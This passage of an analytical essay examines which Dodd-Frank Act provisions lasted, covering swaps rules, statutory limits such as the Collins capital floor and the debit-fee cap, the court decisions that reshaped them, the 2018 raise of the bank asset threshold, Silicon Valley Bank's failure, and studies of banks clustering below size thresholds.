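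Experts consulted for *Swap Regs Still A Work In Progress As Dodd-Frank Turns 10* (Zanki, 2020) credited regulators with making the swaps market more transparent, but thought it was too early to call the effort a success. The SEC still had eight rules to finish for its part of the market at that point, and it has since adopted them. Regulators also wrote collateral requirements for swaps that do not go through a clearinghouse. The GAO concluded that the agencies had "largely harmonized" these requirements, according to *GAO Issues Report on Agency Coordination and Financial Market Impact*.

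Clearing also shows why Geithner wanted to leave details to regulators. Many of the swaps in the CFTC's original requirement used LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate that banks had manipulated and that regulators decided to phase out. In 2022, the commission replaced them with swaps based on new benchmarks. If Congress had listed the LIBOR swaps in the statute, it would have had to pass a bill to update the requirement.

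The clearing rules had several advantages that the pay rules lacked. The world's largest economies had agreed on clearing in 2009, so an American retreat would have caused trouble with foreign regulators. Clearinghouses stood to lose fees, and banks have spent heavily on the systems needed for clearing. As Patashnik's argument would predict, a delegated rule can be safe if repeal would cost enough firms money.

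Counts of finished rules still overstate the Act's effect. The SEC lists both the Volcker Rule and the rule on minerals from the Congo conflict as adopted, but the agencies have weakened the Volcker Rule twice. In April 2017, after a court had struck down part of the minerals rule, SEC staff said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that skipped its most demanding step, an investigation of their supply chains. The rule's text remained in place, but companies had much less reason to follow it.

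### How two Supreme Court decisions change the choice

*Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference in 2024, so a new administration can no longer simply switch from one reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute to another. But the Court said Congress can still give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to define a term or do what is "appropriate". Judges then check only that the agency has stayed within the limits of that discretion and given good reasons.

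Sponsors of a reform therefore have to be clearer about what they are delegating. In 2012, for example, a judge threw out the CFTC's first rule on commodity trading limits because the commission had treated the disputed words about "appropriate" limits as clear when they were ambiguous. He sent the question back to the commission, which eventually read its mandate more narrowly and adopted limits in 2020. Today a judge would have to settle the meaning, and the sponsors would depend on the judge reading it their way.

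*Loper Bright* also gives agencies a reason to write rules early. The Court said that an agency's reading of a law deserves more respect if the agency adopted it around the time the law passed and has kept to it since. A strict rule issued in the first year or two, while the law's sponsors are still in office, now has an advantage over a later reinterpretation of the same words. An agency that takes thirteen years, as the consumer bureau did with lending data, has a much weaker claim to that respect.

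But the decision does little to stop most of the rollbacks described here. The consumer bureau raised the lending threshold by using its power to grant exemptions, and such a change does not depend on *Chevron*. Agencies can still fail to write a rule or decline to enforce one. Old rules have also become easier to challenge. Three days after *Loper Bright*, the Court decided in *Corner Post* that the six-year limit for challenging a regulation generally starts when the regulation first harms the person suing, so a company that opens in 2026 may be able to challenge a rule from 2013.

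*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned how much Congress can delegate. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telephone companies to pay for subsidized phone and internet service. Congress had set no maximum amount or rate, and the challengers argued that it had therefore handed over its power to tax. The Court rejected this argument six to three. The majority thought the statute set clear enough limits, because it described which services the program should support and let the commission raise only what was "sufficient" to pay for them.

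If the challengers had won, opponents of Dodd-Frank could have used the decision against many of its broad instructions. Because they lost, reformers can still pass a law without agreeing on a number. But a broad grant of power is also constitutional when an appointee hostile to the reform uses it. A regulator told to set "appropriate" capital requirements, for example, can raise or lower them, though the Collins amendment sets a floor.

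## Whether the provisions written into the statute lasted

The Collins amendment is one of the provisions in which Congress itself limited regulators' discretion. If Kaufman was right that a limit in a statute outlasts the people appointed to apply it, such provisions should have held up better than the delegated rules. The five below are a reasonable test because their fates differ so much, although most also leave something to an agency.

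| Section | What the text does | Date of effect | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 716 | Denies "Federal assistance" to any "swaps entity" | July 2013, put off to July 2015 for the big banks | Covers one narrow class of swaps |
| 939G | Gives an SEC exemption for rating agencies "no force or effect" | July 22, 2010 | Text intact, with almost no effect |
| 171 | Stops regulators from setting bank capital minimums below a floor | July 2010, with a phase-in for some older securities | In force, with an exception for insurers |
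| 1075 | Requires debit-card fees to be "reasonable and proportional" to cost | July 2011 | Text intact; an appeals court has ordered the Fed to rewrite its cap |
| 1400(c) | Puts mortgage provisions into force if the rules are late | January 21, 2013 | The deadline has passed, and most of the rules met it |

### Swaps that banks were supposed to give up

Section 716 barred swaps dealers from federal help such as deposit insurance and most loans from the Federal Reserve. No large bank can do without that help, so the big dealers would have had to move the affected trades into separate companies with their own capital. This separation was meant to keep losses on those trades away from insured deposits.

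The ban was narrow. Banks could keep swaps that they used to hedge their own risks, along with swaps on interest rates, currencies, gold and silver, which made up the great bulk of the market. They could also keep credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against a borrower's default, if a clearinghouse stood behind them. They would have had to move credit default swaps without a clearinghouse and most swaps on shares, farm goods and energy.

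Congress set the ban to start in July 2013 but told regulators to allow insured banks up to two more years. The big dealers got the full two years, so for them the ban would have started on July 16, 2015 (Skadden, *Congress Lessens Impact of Swaps Push-Out Rule*, 2014).

They never had to comply. In October 2013 the House voted 292 to 122 to narrow the ban, but the Senate did not take up the bill. The next year, supporters put much the same language into a $1.1 trillion spending bill, which the Senate could less easily ignore. The House passed that bill 219 to 206 and the Senate 56 to 40, and President Obama signed it on December 16, 2014, although his administration had objected to the swaps provision.

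The ban now covers only what the amendment calls "structured finance swaps", as Davis Polk's *Swaps Pushout Provision Amended* explains. These are swaps based on asset-backed securities, which pay investors from a pool of loans. Banks can keep even these swaps if they use them for hedging, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Pres. Obama Signs Bill Enacting Significant Amendments to Swaps Push-Out Requirements* (2014).

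Earlier drafts of the spending bill would also have exempted small banks from the Volcker Rule and made the consumer bureau depend on yearly appropriations. Negotiators dropped most of these proposals, according to the Center for Financial Stability's *Senate Approves Appropriations Bill Amending Swaps Push-Out Rule* (2014), but the defenders of section 716 could apparently be pushed to trade it away.

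One reason is that section 716 had few defenders with standing in finance. Volcker, Bair and Ben Bernanke, who then chaired the Fed, had all criticized a broader version in 2010, partly because it might push trades toward firms that regulators watched less closely. Another reason is that the ban was delayed. Seven months before the start date, the banks still faced most of the cost of complying, so they had a strong reason to keep fighting. If the ban had started in 2011, some of them would already have reorganized and might have cared less.

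The same amendment fixed a drafting mistake. The exceptions in the original text applied only to "insured" institutions, so they left out most American branches of foreign banks, which have no deposit insurance. The Fed had corrected this by rule in 2013, well before Congress did, which slightly supports Geithner's view that regulators adapt faster.

### Liability that the rating agencies refused

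Section 939G is about as close to self-executing as a provision can get. Companies that sell securities to the public must file a registration statement. If an expert, such as an auditor, agrees to be quoted in it, investors can sue that expert over a serious misstatement, and the expert's main defense is to show that it investigated properly. For almost thirty years, SEC Rule 436(g) exempted the large credit rating agencies from this liability. Congress canceled the exemption in a single sentence that took effect on July 22, 2010, the day after the president signed the Act.

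An issuer now needed a rating agency's written consent to include a rating, and Chapman and Cutler's *Repeal of Rule 436(g)* (2013) explains that consenting made the agency liable as an expert. The agencies refused. Most issuers could leave ratings out, but a separate SEC regulation required issuers of asset-backed securities to disclose any rating the sale depended on, and nearly all their sales depended on one. These issuers therefore could not make a registered sale without breaking one rule or the other.

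Ford's lending arm reportedly had to pull a $1.08 billion sale of securities backed by car loans that week, as did another issuer with a sale of its own, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*. Late on July 22, the day section 939G took effect, SEC staff sent Ford a no-action letter, which is a promise not to recommend enforcement if a firm does something the rules appear to forbid. The letter allowed issuers of asset-backed securities to leave the ratings out, and Ford went ahead with its sale.

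The relief was originally due to expire on January 24, 2011 (Hamilton, 2010). But the staff renewed it on November 23, 2010, without an end date, as Orrick's *SEC Extends Ford Motor Credit “No Action” Letter* reported. The staff did not ask for public comments before granting the relief or renewing it. In January 2022, ten organizations and individuals asked the SEC to withdraw the relief, in a letter published in Americans for Financial Reform's *Letters to Regulators* (2022). The SEC does not appear to have done so.

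The staff left section 939G in place and acknowledged in the SEC's letter (2010) that the old exemption was gone. But they stopped enforcing the disclosure requirement that had made issuers include ratings in the document, so issuers no longer needed the agencies' consent and the agencies faced no new liability. Congress had written a provision that had no effect without an SEC regulation, and had left the SEC free to waive that regulation.

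The private lawsuits that Farhang studied did not help here, because investors can sue a rating agency as an expert only over a rating in the registration statement.

The SEC had a decent reason for acting, because asset-backed securities financed a lot of car loans and credit-card lending, and the economy was weak. But because it gave in on the first day, it never found out whether the rating agencies would have kept refusing. They earned large fees from these deals, and issuers might have offered them more to take the risk. Or the whole business might have moved to private sales, where the liability would not apply. A House committee approved a bill to repeal section 939G in 2011, but the bill went no further, presumably because the letter had made repeal unnecessary.

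### The floor under bank capital

Section 171, the Collins amendment, limits what regulators may do, and it has lasted much better. Soon after the Act passed, senior American regulators were agreeing with the industry's complaints about it, according to *US regulators uneasy with Collins Amendment*, but they have had to comply with it for sixteen years.

Section 171 was aimed at a feature of the Basel standards that let the largest banks use their own models to estimate how risky their assets were. A bank whose model gave optimistic estimates could hold less capital than a small bank with the same loans. Under section 171, the minimum capital requirements for a large bank or its parent company cannot be lower than the "generally applicable" ones, which regulators set for insured banks of every size. They also cannot be "quantitatively lower" than the requirements for insured banks on the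 day the Act passed.

Suppose a bank's assets come to $600 billion when its own models adjust them for risk, and $800 billion under the standardized method that applies to all banks. With a minimum ratio of 8%, the bank would need $48 billion of capital under its models and $64 billion under the standardized method, so it must have $64 billion. Today the eight largest American banks and a few other big international ones do both calculations and must meet the stricter requirement, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration*.

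Section 171 also stopped large bank holding companies from counting trust preferred securities, a mixture of debt and shares, as highest-quality capital. Congress phased this in over three years from January 2013. The banks replaced the securities with better capital, a change that a later Congress could not easily have undone.

The amendment did contain a mistake. It covered every company that owned an insured bank or savings institution, including some insurers. It also covered non-bank firms that the council of regulators had placed under the Fed, such as AIG and Prudential. Insurers hold long-term bonds against promises to policyholders, a very different business from taking deposits. The Fed said the wording required it to apply bank-style capital minimums to insurers anyway. Collins said she had never intended this and sponsored a bill to fix it. The bill passed both chambers without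 a recorded vote, and Obama signed it on December 18, 2014, two days after he signed the law that removed most of section 716.

So Congress can repair a statute when the fix does not reopen the main argument. Even so, Congress took more than four years to correct a problem that the industry, the Fed and the amendment's author all agreed on.

The real test of section 171 is the set of new capital rules that regulators proposed in March 2026. The Fed voted 6 to 1 for the proposal, and the FDIC approved it unanimously, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. The largest banks would replace their two calculations with a single "expanded risk-based approach", as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* explains. Smaller banks would use a revised version of the standardized method.

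The regulators did not explain how a single calculation fits with section 171. Critics told the Fed in a comment letter that, by its own figures, the proposals would violate the section, because the largest banks' risk-weighted assets would be lower under the new approach than under the method for smaller banks. In the example, that would be like abolishing the $800 billion calculation and keeping the $600 billion one. Lawyers quoted in *Can US regulators keep Collins happy with one capital stack?* think the proposals can still comply, even though they would remove the floor from the rulebook. Some interviewees thought regulators might need to explain themselves more fully to keep lawmakers' support.

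Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called for an end to the double calculation in July 2025. *Has the Collins Amendment reached its endgame?* suggests he did so because the floor had come to look irrelevant. Under earlier plans, the new approach would nearly always have required more capital than the floor did. That is a fair argument for ending the double calculation, but it fails if the critics are right about the new figures.

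Section 171 gives those critics grounds to sue if they can find a plaintiff with standing. A smaller competitor might be able to argue that it faces stricter rules than a much larger one, but judges could easily find that harm too indirect.

The floor also does not protect capital requirements above it. Large banks must hold buffers on top of the minimum, and regulators do not treat these as part of the minimum that section 171 covers. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports regulators' estimate that the new proposal would raise required capital at the biggest banks by 1.6%, compared with 9% for a larger group of banks under a 2023 proposal. Three other recent rules would more than offset the 1.6% increase. Regulators can therefore reduce total capital considerably without changing the Collins floor. They can also lower the floor itself, down to the 2010 level, by relaxing the standard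 for all banks.

### Debit-card fees

When a customer pays with a debit card, the shop's bank pays a fee to the customer's bank and passes the cost on to the shop. In section 1075, which Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois sponsored, Congress required this fee to be "reasonable and proportional" to what the transaction costs the customer's bank. It ordered the Fed to write standards for judging whether a fee met that requirement, and exempted banks with less than $10 billion in assets.

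Banks tried to stop the fee limits in Congress. On June 8, 2011, the Senate voted on a proposal to delay them. Fifty-four senators supported the delay and 45 opposed it, but it needed 60 votes, so the fee limits were within the gridlock interval.

Three weeks later the Fed gave the banks much of what they had failed to get from the Senate. In December 2010 it had proposed a cap of 12 cents. The final rule allowed 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase, and one more cent for banks that met fraud-prevention standards. With that extra cent, the cap on a $40 purchase was 24 cents, twice the proposal. Linney’s Pizza (2026), a restaurant challenging the cap in court, attributes the change to lobbying by the banks. The Fed said it had decided to count more kinds of cost. The fee had averaged about 44 cents before the Act, so even the higher cap saved shops a lot of money.

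The legal argument is about which costs the Fed may count. Congress told it to consider the "incremental cost" of authorizing, clearing and settling a particular transaction, and not to consider "other costs" that "are not specific to a particular electronic debit transaction". Merchants say every cost falls into one of these two groups. The Fed thought it could include a third group, costs that come from particular transactions but not from authorizing, clearing or settling them, such as fraud losses. Part of the dispute was over the word "which" and the missing comma before it.

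A federal judge in Washington agreed with the merchants in 2013. The appeals court there reversed the decision in 2014, relying on *Chevron* deference, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA files amicus brief urging Eighth Circuit to reverse vacatur* (2026). The matter seemed settled once the six-year limit for challenging the 2011 rule ran out in 2017.

Corner Post, a truck stop in North Dakota, opened in 2018 and joined a lawsuit against the rule in 2021. The lower courts dismissed the case as too late, but the Supreme Court revived it in 2024, by 6 to 3, because the rule could not have harmed the truck stop before it opened. The Court had just overruled *Chevron*, so Corner Post could ask judges who owed the Fed no deference whether the rule followed the statute. The 2014 decision was still precedent in Washington but did not bind courts in North Dakota.

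In August 2025 the North Dakota judge found that the Fed had exceeded its authority and ordered the whole rule canceled. He put the order on hold during the appeal because canceling the rule would have left, in his words, "a completely unregulated market" for fees. On October 26, 2026, the Eighth Circuit appeals court unanimously upheld his decision, finding that the Fed had been "considering what it was supposed to ignore", according to KFGO's *Appeals court upholds ruling in favor of North Dakota truck stop* (2026). The Fed must write a new rule, but the old cap stays in place while the Fed can still appeal.

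In September 2025 a federal judge in Kentucky went the other way and upheld the cap against a challenge from Linney's Pizza, according to LexingtonKY.news' *Judge upholds Fed’s debit-card fee rule, rejects Frankfort pizzeria’s challenge*. *Debit fee battle 'huge looming threat' to large retail banks* (Pizzolato, 2026) reports that the Sixth Circuit had scheduled a hearing for October 2026. The court had not ruled by November 3. If it sides with the Fed, the Supreme Court will probably have to resolve the disagreement. Pizzolato names JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo as the banks with the most to lose.

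Durbin has filed a brief supporting the truck stop (Office of Senator Dick Durbin, *Durbin Files Amicus Brief In Support Of The U.S. District Court*, 2026). The American Bankers Association argues that banks have invested billions of dollars relying on the existing rule. It also argues that shops have not passed their savings on to customers. That may be true, but it is more an argument against the law than a defense of the Fed's reading of it.

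This case offers both encouragement and caution to people who want a reform to last. The statutory standard survived a hostile majority in the Senate and let merchants challenge a weak rule fifteen years later. Merchants had a lot of money at stake and were well organized, unlike most people who benefit from financial regulation. Banks still collected the higher fee for all fifteen years. And because the standard contains no number, canceling the Fed's rule would leave it unclear what fees the law allowed. Congress could have included a temporary cap of, say, 15 cents to apply whenever the Fed had no valid rule.

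The Fed could also lower the cap without a court order. In 2023 it proposed reducing the main part of the fee from 21 cents to 14.4 cents because banks' costs had fallen. ABA Banking Journal still described the proposal as pending in September 2025.

Under Section 1075, card networks also cannot stop a shop from requiring a minimum purchase of up to $10 for credit cards. This rule took effect in July 2010 without any action by the Fed. Hardly anyone disputes it, and shops still post signs stating their minimums.

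### A deadline with consequences

The judge in North Dakota worried about what would happen with no rule in place. In the mortgage title, Congress had already provided for that situation with a statutory hammer, a provision that takes effect automatically if regulators miss the deadline for issuing rules.

A section of the mortgage title would normally take effect together with the rules that carried it out. But under section 1400(c), any section whose final rules had not come out within 18 months after the consumer bureau took over its powers would take effect anyway, according to the note to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. The Treasury had set the transfer of powers for July 21, 2011, according to the copy of the Code on Justia, so the deadline was January 21, 2013.

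Lenders needed the bureau to finish the rule on time. The statute's most important section forbids lenders from making a home loan without a reasonable, good-faith finding that the borrower can repay it. A borrower who later faces foreclosure can use a violation to reduce what they owe. The statute also describes "qualified mortgages", which lenders can presume meet the test, but it leaves many of the details open. Without a rule, lenders would have had to guess how a court might judge each loan several years later.

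The bureau finished the main rules on time. It issued the rule on ability to repay on January 10, 2013, and the last of that month's rules, on how lenders pay loan officers, on January 20, one day before the deadline. Several did not appear in the Federal Register until after January 21, but the statute only required the bureau to issue them by then. Most took effect in January 2014, within the year the statute allowed.

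The same bureau took until 2023 to write the rule on small-business lending, which had no hammer provision. The hammer may not explain the difference in speed, because the bureau's leaders in 2013 strongly supported the mortgage rules and might have hurried anyway. Leaders who opposed the small-business rule also ran the bureau for several of the years it was late.

The bureau also avoided the hammer for the sections that required new disclosures to borrowers. It wanted to combine these disclosures with other mortgage forms it was redesigning but could not finish in time, so in November 2012 it issued a rule that temporarily exempted lenders from the new disclosures. Because this counted as a final rule, it kept the hammer from taking effect. The combined forms came into use in October 2015. Waiting was sensible in this case, since lenders would otherwise have had to change their paperwork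 twice, but an agency that disliked a law could use the same method to delay it.

A hammer provision also has little effect if the statutory text is too vague to follow. The mortgage title requires computer models that estimate house prices to meet "quality control standards" and directs six agencies to write the rules. The agencies finished in 2024, eleven years after the title's deadline. The requirement had taken effect at the deadline without the rules, but the statute gave lenders so little guidance that not much changed.

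Congress had set harsher consequences for missed deadlines in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984, partly because it no longer trusted the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) after the early Reagan years. It ordered the EPA to decide how companies must treat hazardous waste before burying it. For some kinds of waste, if the agency missed its deadline, nobody could bury that waste at all. Chemical companies and landfill owners therefore had a strong interest in the EPA setting the treatment standards on time.

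| Waste | Deadline | If the EPA was late |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | November 8, 1986 | A complete ban on burial |
| Certain other highly toxic wastes | July 8, 1987 | A complete ban on burial |
| First third of the remaining list | August 8, 1988 | Burial only under extra conditions |
| Second third | June 8, 1989 | Burial only under extra conditions |
| Everything left | May 8, 1990 | A complete ban on burial |

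The EPA issued its rule on solvents and dioxins one day early and signed the last big rule on the day of the deadline. For the middle two groups, where companies could keep burying waste if they certified that they had no practical alternative, it left many wastes without a standard and dealt with them later. The agency and the statute were the same throughout, so the severity of the default probably explains much of the difference. But the deadlines for the middle groups also came close together, so the EPA may have postponed whatever it could.

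This is better evidence for hammers than the mortgage rules are, because Congress distrusted the EPA. But a hammer can only make an agency issue a rule, which may be weak or badly reasoned. In 1992 an appeals court struck down parts of the last waste rule because it let companies dilute some wastes instead of treating them. Congress relaxed the law on that point in 1996. The EPA also used its power to postpone a ban by up to two years where the country had too few treatment plants, much as the consumer bureau used its exemptions.

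### What the survivors had in common

Congress removed the text of only one of the five provisions in a contested vote, and opponents of that provision needed a spending bill to do it. Krehbiel's model therefore predicts fairly well which provisions stay in the statute book. It is much worse at predicting whether they have any effect, because it leaves out the SEC's staff, who disabled section 939G in a day.

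The sections that worked best did not depend on anyone's cooperation. The Collins floor stays in place if bank regulators do nothing, and the mortgage sections would have taken effect even if the consumer bureau had done nothing. By contrast, Section 939G depended on rating agencies voluntarily exposing themselves to lawsuits, and Section 716 depended on the largest banks breaking up a profitable business on a date several years away.

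Whether a provision lasts also depends on who is harmed when it stops working. Merchants notice an excessive card fee every month and have trade associations to complain for them, but an investor in car loans may not know that rating agencies were supposed to be liable.

The five cases were chosen because their outcomes differ, so they cannot show how often statutory text lasts. They may make it look more fragile than it is, because they leave out provisions that nobody attacked, such as the $250,000 limit on deposit insurance. But legislators can usually write a firm rule into a statute only if it already has strong support, and that support, rather than the statutory text, may protect it later. A moderate Republican proposed section 171, the capital floor, and the FDIC backed it, while leading regulators disliked section 716, the swaps ban, from the start. If Congress had left both to the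 agencies, the capital floor might still have done better than the swaps ban.

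## Whether numerical thresholds held

Congress narrowed the swaps ban in a spending bill, but it changed the Dodd-Frank Act's best-known threshold in an ordinary bill that won votes from both parties. Section 165 required the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets. Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion in 2018, and a bank with $212 billion in assets failed five years later.

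### Why drafters use a number

With a numerical threshold, a company knows in advance whether a law covers it and has little to argue about in court; a bank with $60 billion in assets, for example, could not argue there that it was harmless. The alternative is to designate firms one at a time, as the council of regulators did with large non-bank firms, none of which is still designated.

Daniel Tarullo (2015), testifying to the Senate while he was at the Fed, said that Congress tends to make particular kinds of bank regulation compulsory after a crisis, and that this guards against supervisors relaxing as memories fade. Changing a threshold in a statute takes an act of Congress, which gives people a chance to object.

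Section 165 still left the Fed some choices. The Fed had to make the standards stricter for larger and more complex banks, and it could raise the $50 billion threshold for a few requirements, such as plans for winding a bank down. It could not raise the threshold for the rules on liquidity and risk management, or for the stress tests, in which the Fed estimates a bank's losses in a hypothetical recession.

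The threshold was weak because nobody could show why it should be $50 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* compares banks of different sizes and finds no natural point at which they become dangerous to the financial system. Regulators score banks on twelve indicators, including their links to other financial firms, and treat a score above 130 as a sign of global importance. At the end of 2015, State Street had $245 billion in assets and a score of 148, while Capital One had $334 billion and a score of 20. About half the banks above $50 billion scored less than 15.

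Tarullo saw one advantage in a threshold as low as $50 billion. Nobody thought a bank of that size was too big to fail, so the law did not create a list of banks that investors would expect the government to rescue.

### From $50 billion to $250 billion

Some of the people who wanted a higher threshold had helped create or enforce the original one. Tarullo suggested $100 billion in 2014. He told the Senate that a bank with $60 billion or $70 billion in assets had to spend heavily on data and models for the stress tests, and that the Fed learned fairly little from the results. Barney Frank called the threshold a "mistake" in a 2016 radio interview, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Dodd-Frank Author* (2016). He suggested $125 billion and regretted that Congress had not indexed the threshold to inflation.

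Frank was by then a director of Signature Bank, which was growing toward $50 billion. But the Fed's Janet Yellen and Jerome Powell also supported an increase, as the American Bankers Association (2018) told lawmakers in a fact sheet. The association acknowledged that not all of these officials wanted a threshold as high as $250 billion. A Bipartisan Policy Center task force did recommend that figure.

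The Senate passed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act 67 to 31 in March 2018, with 17 votes from the Democratic caucus. The House passed it 258 to 159, with 33 Democrats in favor, and President Trump signed it on May 24.

| Bank's assets | Stricter standards before the 2018 Act | Stricter standards under the 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion to $100 billion | Compulsory | None, except a duty to have a risk committee |
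| $100 billion to $250 billion | Compulsory | Fed stress tests, plus whatever else the Fed chooses to apply |
| $250 billion or more | Compulsory | Compulsory |

The eight American banks that regulators class as globally important stayed under the stricter standards whatever their size.

For banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, Congress had left most of what was once a statutory requirement to the Fed's discretion. The Fed used that discretion in its "tailoring rule" of October 2019, which sorted large banks into four categories and gave this group the lightest treatment.

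Opponents of S.2155 thought its supporters had misled people about who would benefit. Americans for Financial Reform's *Famous Last Words on S.2155* (2023) quotes Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, promising relief for "smaller financial institutions". Tillis also said of the $250 billion threshold, "I think we have to go beyond that."

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds. Most of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value, and the technology companies began to draw down their accounts.

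On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on March 10. California's bank regulator closed the bank that day.

In an April 2023 review, Federal Reserve staff put SVB's directors and managers first among the causes of its failure. They also found that supervisors had been slow to understand the bank's problems and to make it fix them. Finally, they found that the Fed's response to the 2018 Act, together with a less assertive approach from its leaders, had "impeded effective supervision". The table gives their comparison of the rules SVB faced with those it would have faced without the 2018 and 2019 changes.

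| Requirement | SVB's position in March 2023 | Without the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fed stress test | First test due in 2024 | A test every year from 2020 |
| Enough liquid assets for 30 days of heavy withdrawals | Not yet required | Required; SVB had about 91% of the amount in December 2022 and was $8 billion short |
| Unrealized losses on bonds the bank might sell | Left out of its capital ratio, which was 12.1% | Counted, which would have cut capital by $1.9 billion and the ratio to 10.4% |
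| Plan for winding down the parent company | Not required | Required from July 2019 |

Congress was directly responsible for only part of this. Regulators had set the thresholds for the rules on liquid assets and unrealized losses at $250 billion in total assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. The Federal Reserve notes that SVB passed the foreign exposure threshold in 2020, but regulators had replaced it by then. The Fed also chose to stress-test banks of SVB's size only every second year and to give them a long phase-in.

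The statute mattered more while SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets, because the 2018 Act exempted banks of that size from nearly all the enhanced standards. The Fed then raised its own threshold for intensive supervision to $100 billion to match. According to the review, this delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. About eight people supervised the bank before it crossed that threshold in 2021, and a team of 20 took over afterward.

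Michelle Bowman, who voted for the 2019 rules and now leads the Fed's work on supervision, disagrees about why Silicon Valley Bank failed. In March 2026 she blamed the bank's supervisors and managers, according to Schroeder (2026) in *Fed’s Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* points to inflation and the Fed's interest-rate increases instead of the 2018 Act.

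Plenty of evidence supports this view. SVB had exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In 2022 it changed the assumptions in its model instead of reducing the risk, and it removed hedges that would have protected it. Supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against the bank, about three times the number at similar banks. They spent more than seven months preparing an agreement to make the bank fix its problems, but it failed before they delivered the agreement. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) also concluded that supervision had not kept up with the bank's changing risks.

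The Fed conceded in its review that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" (Reg Report, *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023). An extra $8 billion of liquid assets would have covered only a small part of the $140 billion of withdrawals. The Fed's stress tests in those years also assumed a recession with falling interest rates, so they might have missed a bank that was vulnerable to rising ones.

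The capital rule is a better argument for the old system. If SVB had been forced to count its bond losses as they grew, it might have raised money in 2022, before its depositors panicked. The threshold also determined how many people supervised the bank, so the decision to raise it could still be partly to blame even if poor supervision led to the failure. The old rules would probably have made the failure less likely, but one bank is not enough evidence to estimate by how much.

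Bowman has hired a consulting firm, Starling Trust Sciences, to review the failure again. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the first review as rushed and limited in scope. In a June letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators objected that the firm appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, who designed the 2019 rules. According to another letter from the Senate Banking Committee, the firm had reportedly asked for two extensions by July.

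### Banks that stop just below the line

A bank can also avoid a threshold by not growing. In 2014 New York Community Bancorp had close to $50 billion in assets, and its chief executive, Joseph Ficalora, said he did not want to "tiptoe" across that line, according to CFO magazine. Economists look for this behavior by checking whether unusually many banks are just below a threshold, a pattern they call bunching.

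Hou and Warusawitharana (2018), in *Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision*, divided the number of banks up to 20% below a threshold by the number up to 20% above it. They compared this ratio over three years before the crisis and three years after Dodd-Frank, and used $25 billion, where no major rule began, as a check.

| Asset size | Banks below for each bank above, 2003–2006 | Banks below for each bank above, 2015–2017 |
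|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| $25 billion | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| $50 billion | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The result at $10 billion, where company-run stress tests and the debit-card fee limits began, is convincing. The result at $50 billion is much weaker. It is based on an average of 3.4 banks below the threshold and 1.8 above it, so one bank could change the ratio a lot.

New York Fed researchers, writing in Liberty Street Economics (2016), also found bunching at $10 billion. Among banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion in assets, the share of quarterly observations below $10 billion rose from 48% before Dodd-Frank to 77% afterward, according to MReport. Banks between $7 billion and $9 billion showed no such shift.

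Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, estimated what the rules cost from the bunching of banks just below the thresholds. In their model, regulation is a tax on profits that jumps at each threshold. A bank slightly above a threshold will shrink to avoid the tax, but a much larger bank would have to give up too much business. More banks just below the threshold therefore imply a higher tax.

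The estimated cost of the rules was equivalent to a tax of 0.41% of profits at $10 billion in assets and another 0.11% at $50 billion. A bank with $50 billion in assets typically earned 1.6% of that, or $800 million a year, so the two taxes together would cost it $4.16 million, of which the $50 billion threshold accounts for only about $0.9 million. Banks' own estimates were usually much higher. The model measures the cost only for banks near a threshold, and it subtracts any benefit they get from complying. Even so, it suggests that the rules at $50 billion were less of a burden than the campaign against them implied.

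After a 2019 rule raised the size threshold, banks clustered less below the old threshold and began to cluster below the new ones. Siedlarek and Wang (2026), in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, studied banks from 2016 to 2023. Before the rule, about 75% of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. That share fell afterward, and banks crossed $50 billion about twice as often. But a new cluster appeared at around $90 billion, just short of the new $100 billion threshold, and a weaker one appeared below $250 billion. Five banks still grew past $100 billion after the rule took effect.

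### What inflation and growth do to a fixed number

Congress did not index the $50 billion threshold, so if left unchanged, it would have covered smaller and smaller banks in real terms. These are rough figures for what the threshold would have been by early 2026 if it had grown with prices, bank assets or nominal GDP (the economy's output in current dollars).

| Measure | Change since 2010 | $50 billion becomes |
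|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | Up by about half | $75 billion |
| Total assets of insured banks | From about $13 trillion to about $25 trillion | $96 billion |
| Nominal GDP | From about $15 trillion to about $32 trillion | $107 billion |

The drift was much smaller when Congress acted in May 2018. By then, the threshold would have been about $58 billion if it had grown with inflation and about $69 billion if it had grown with GDP, so most of the increase to $250 billion was a decision to cover fewer banks. A threshold that grew with GDP would still have covered SVB in 2020.

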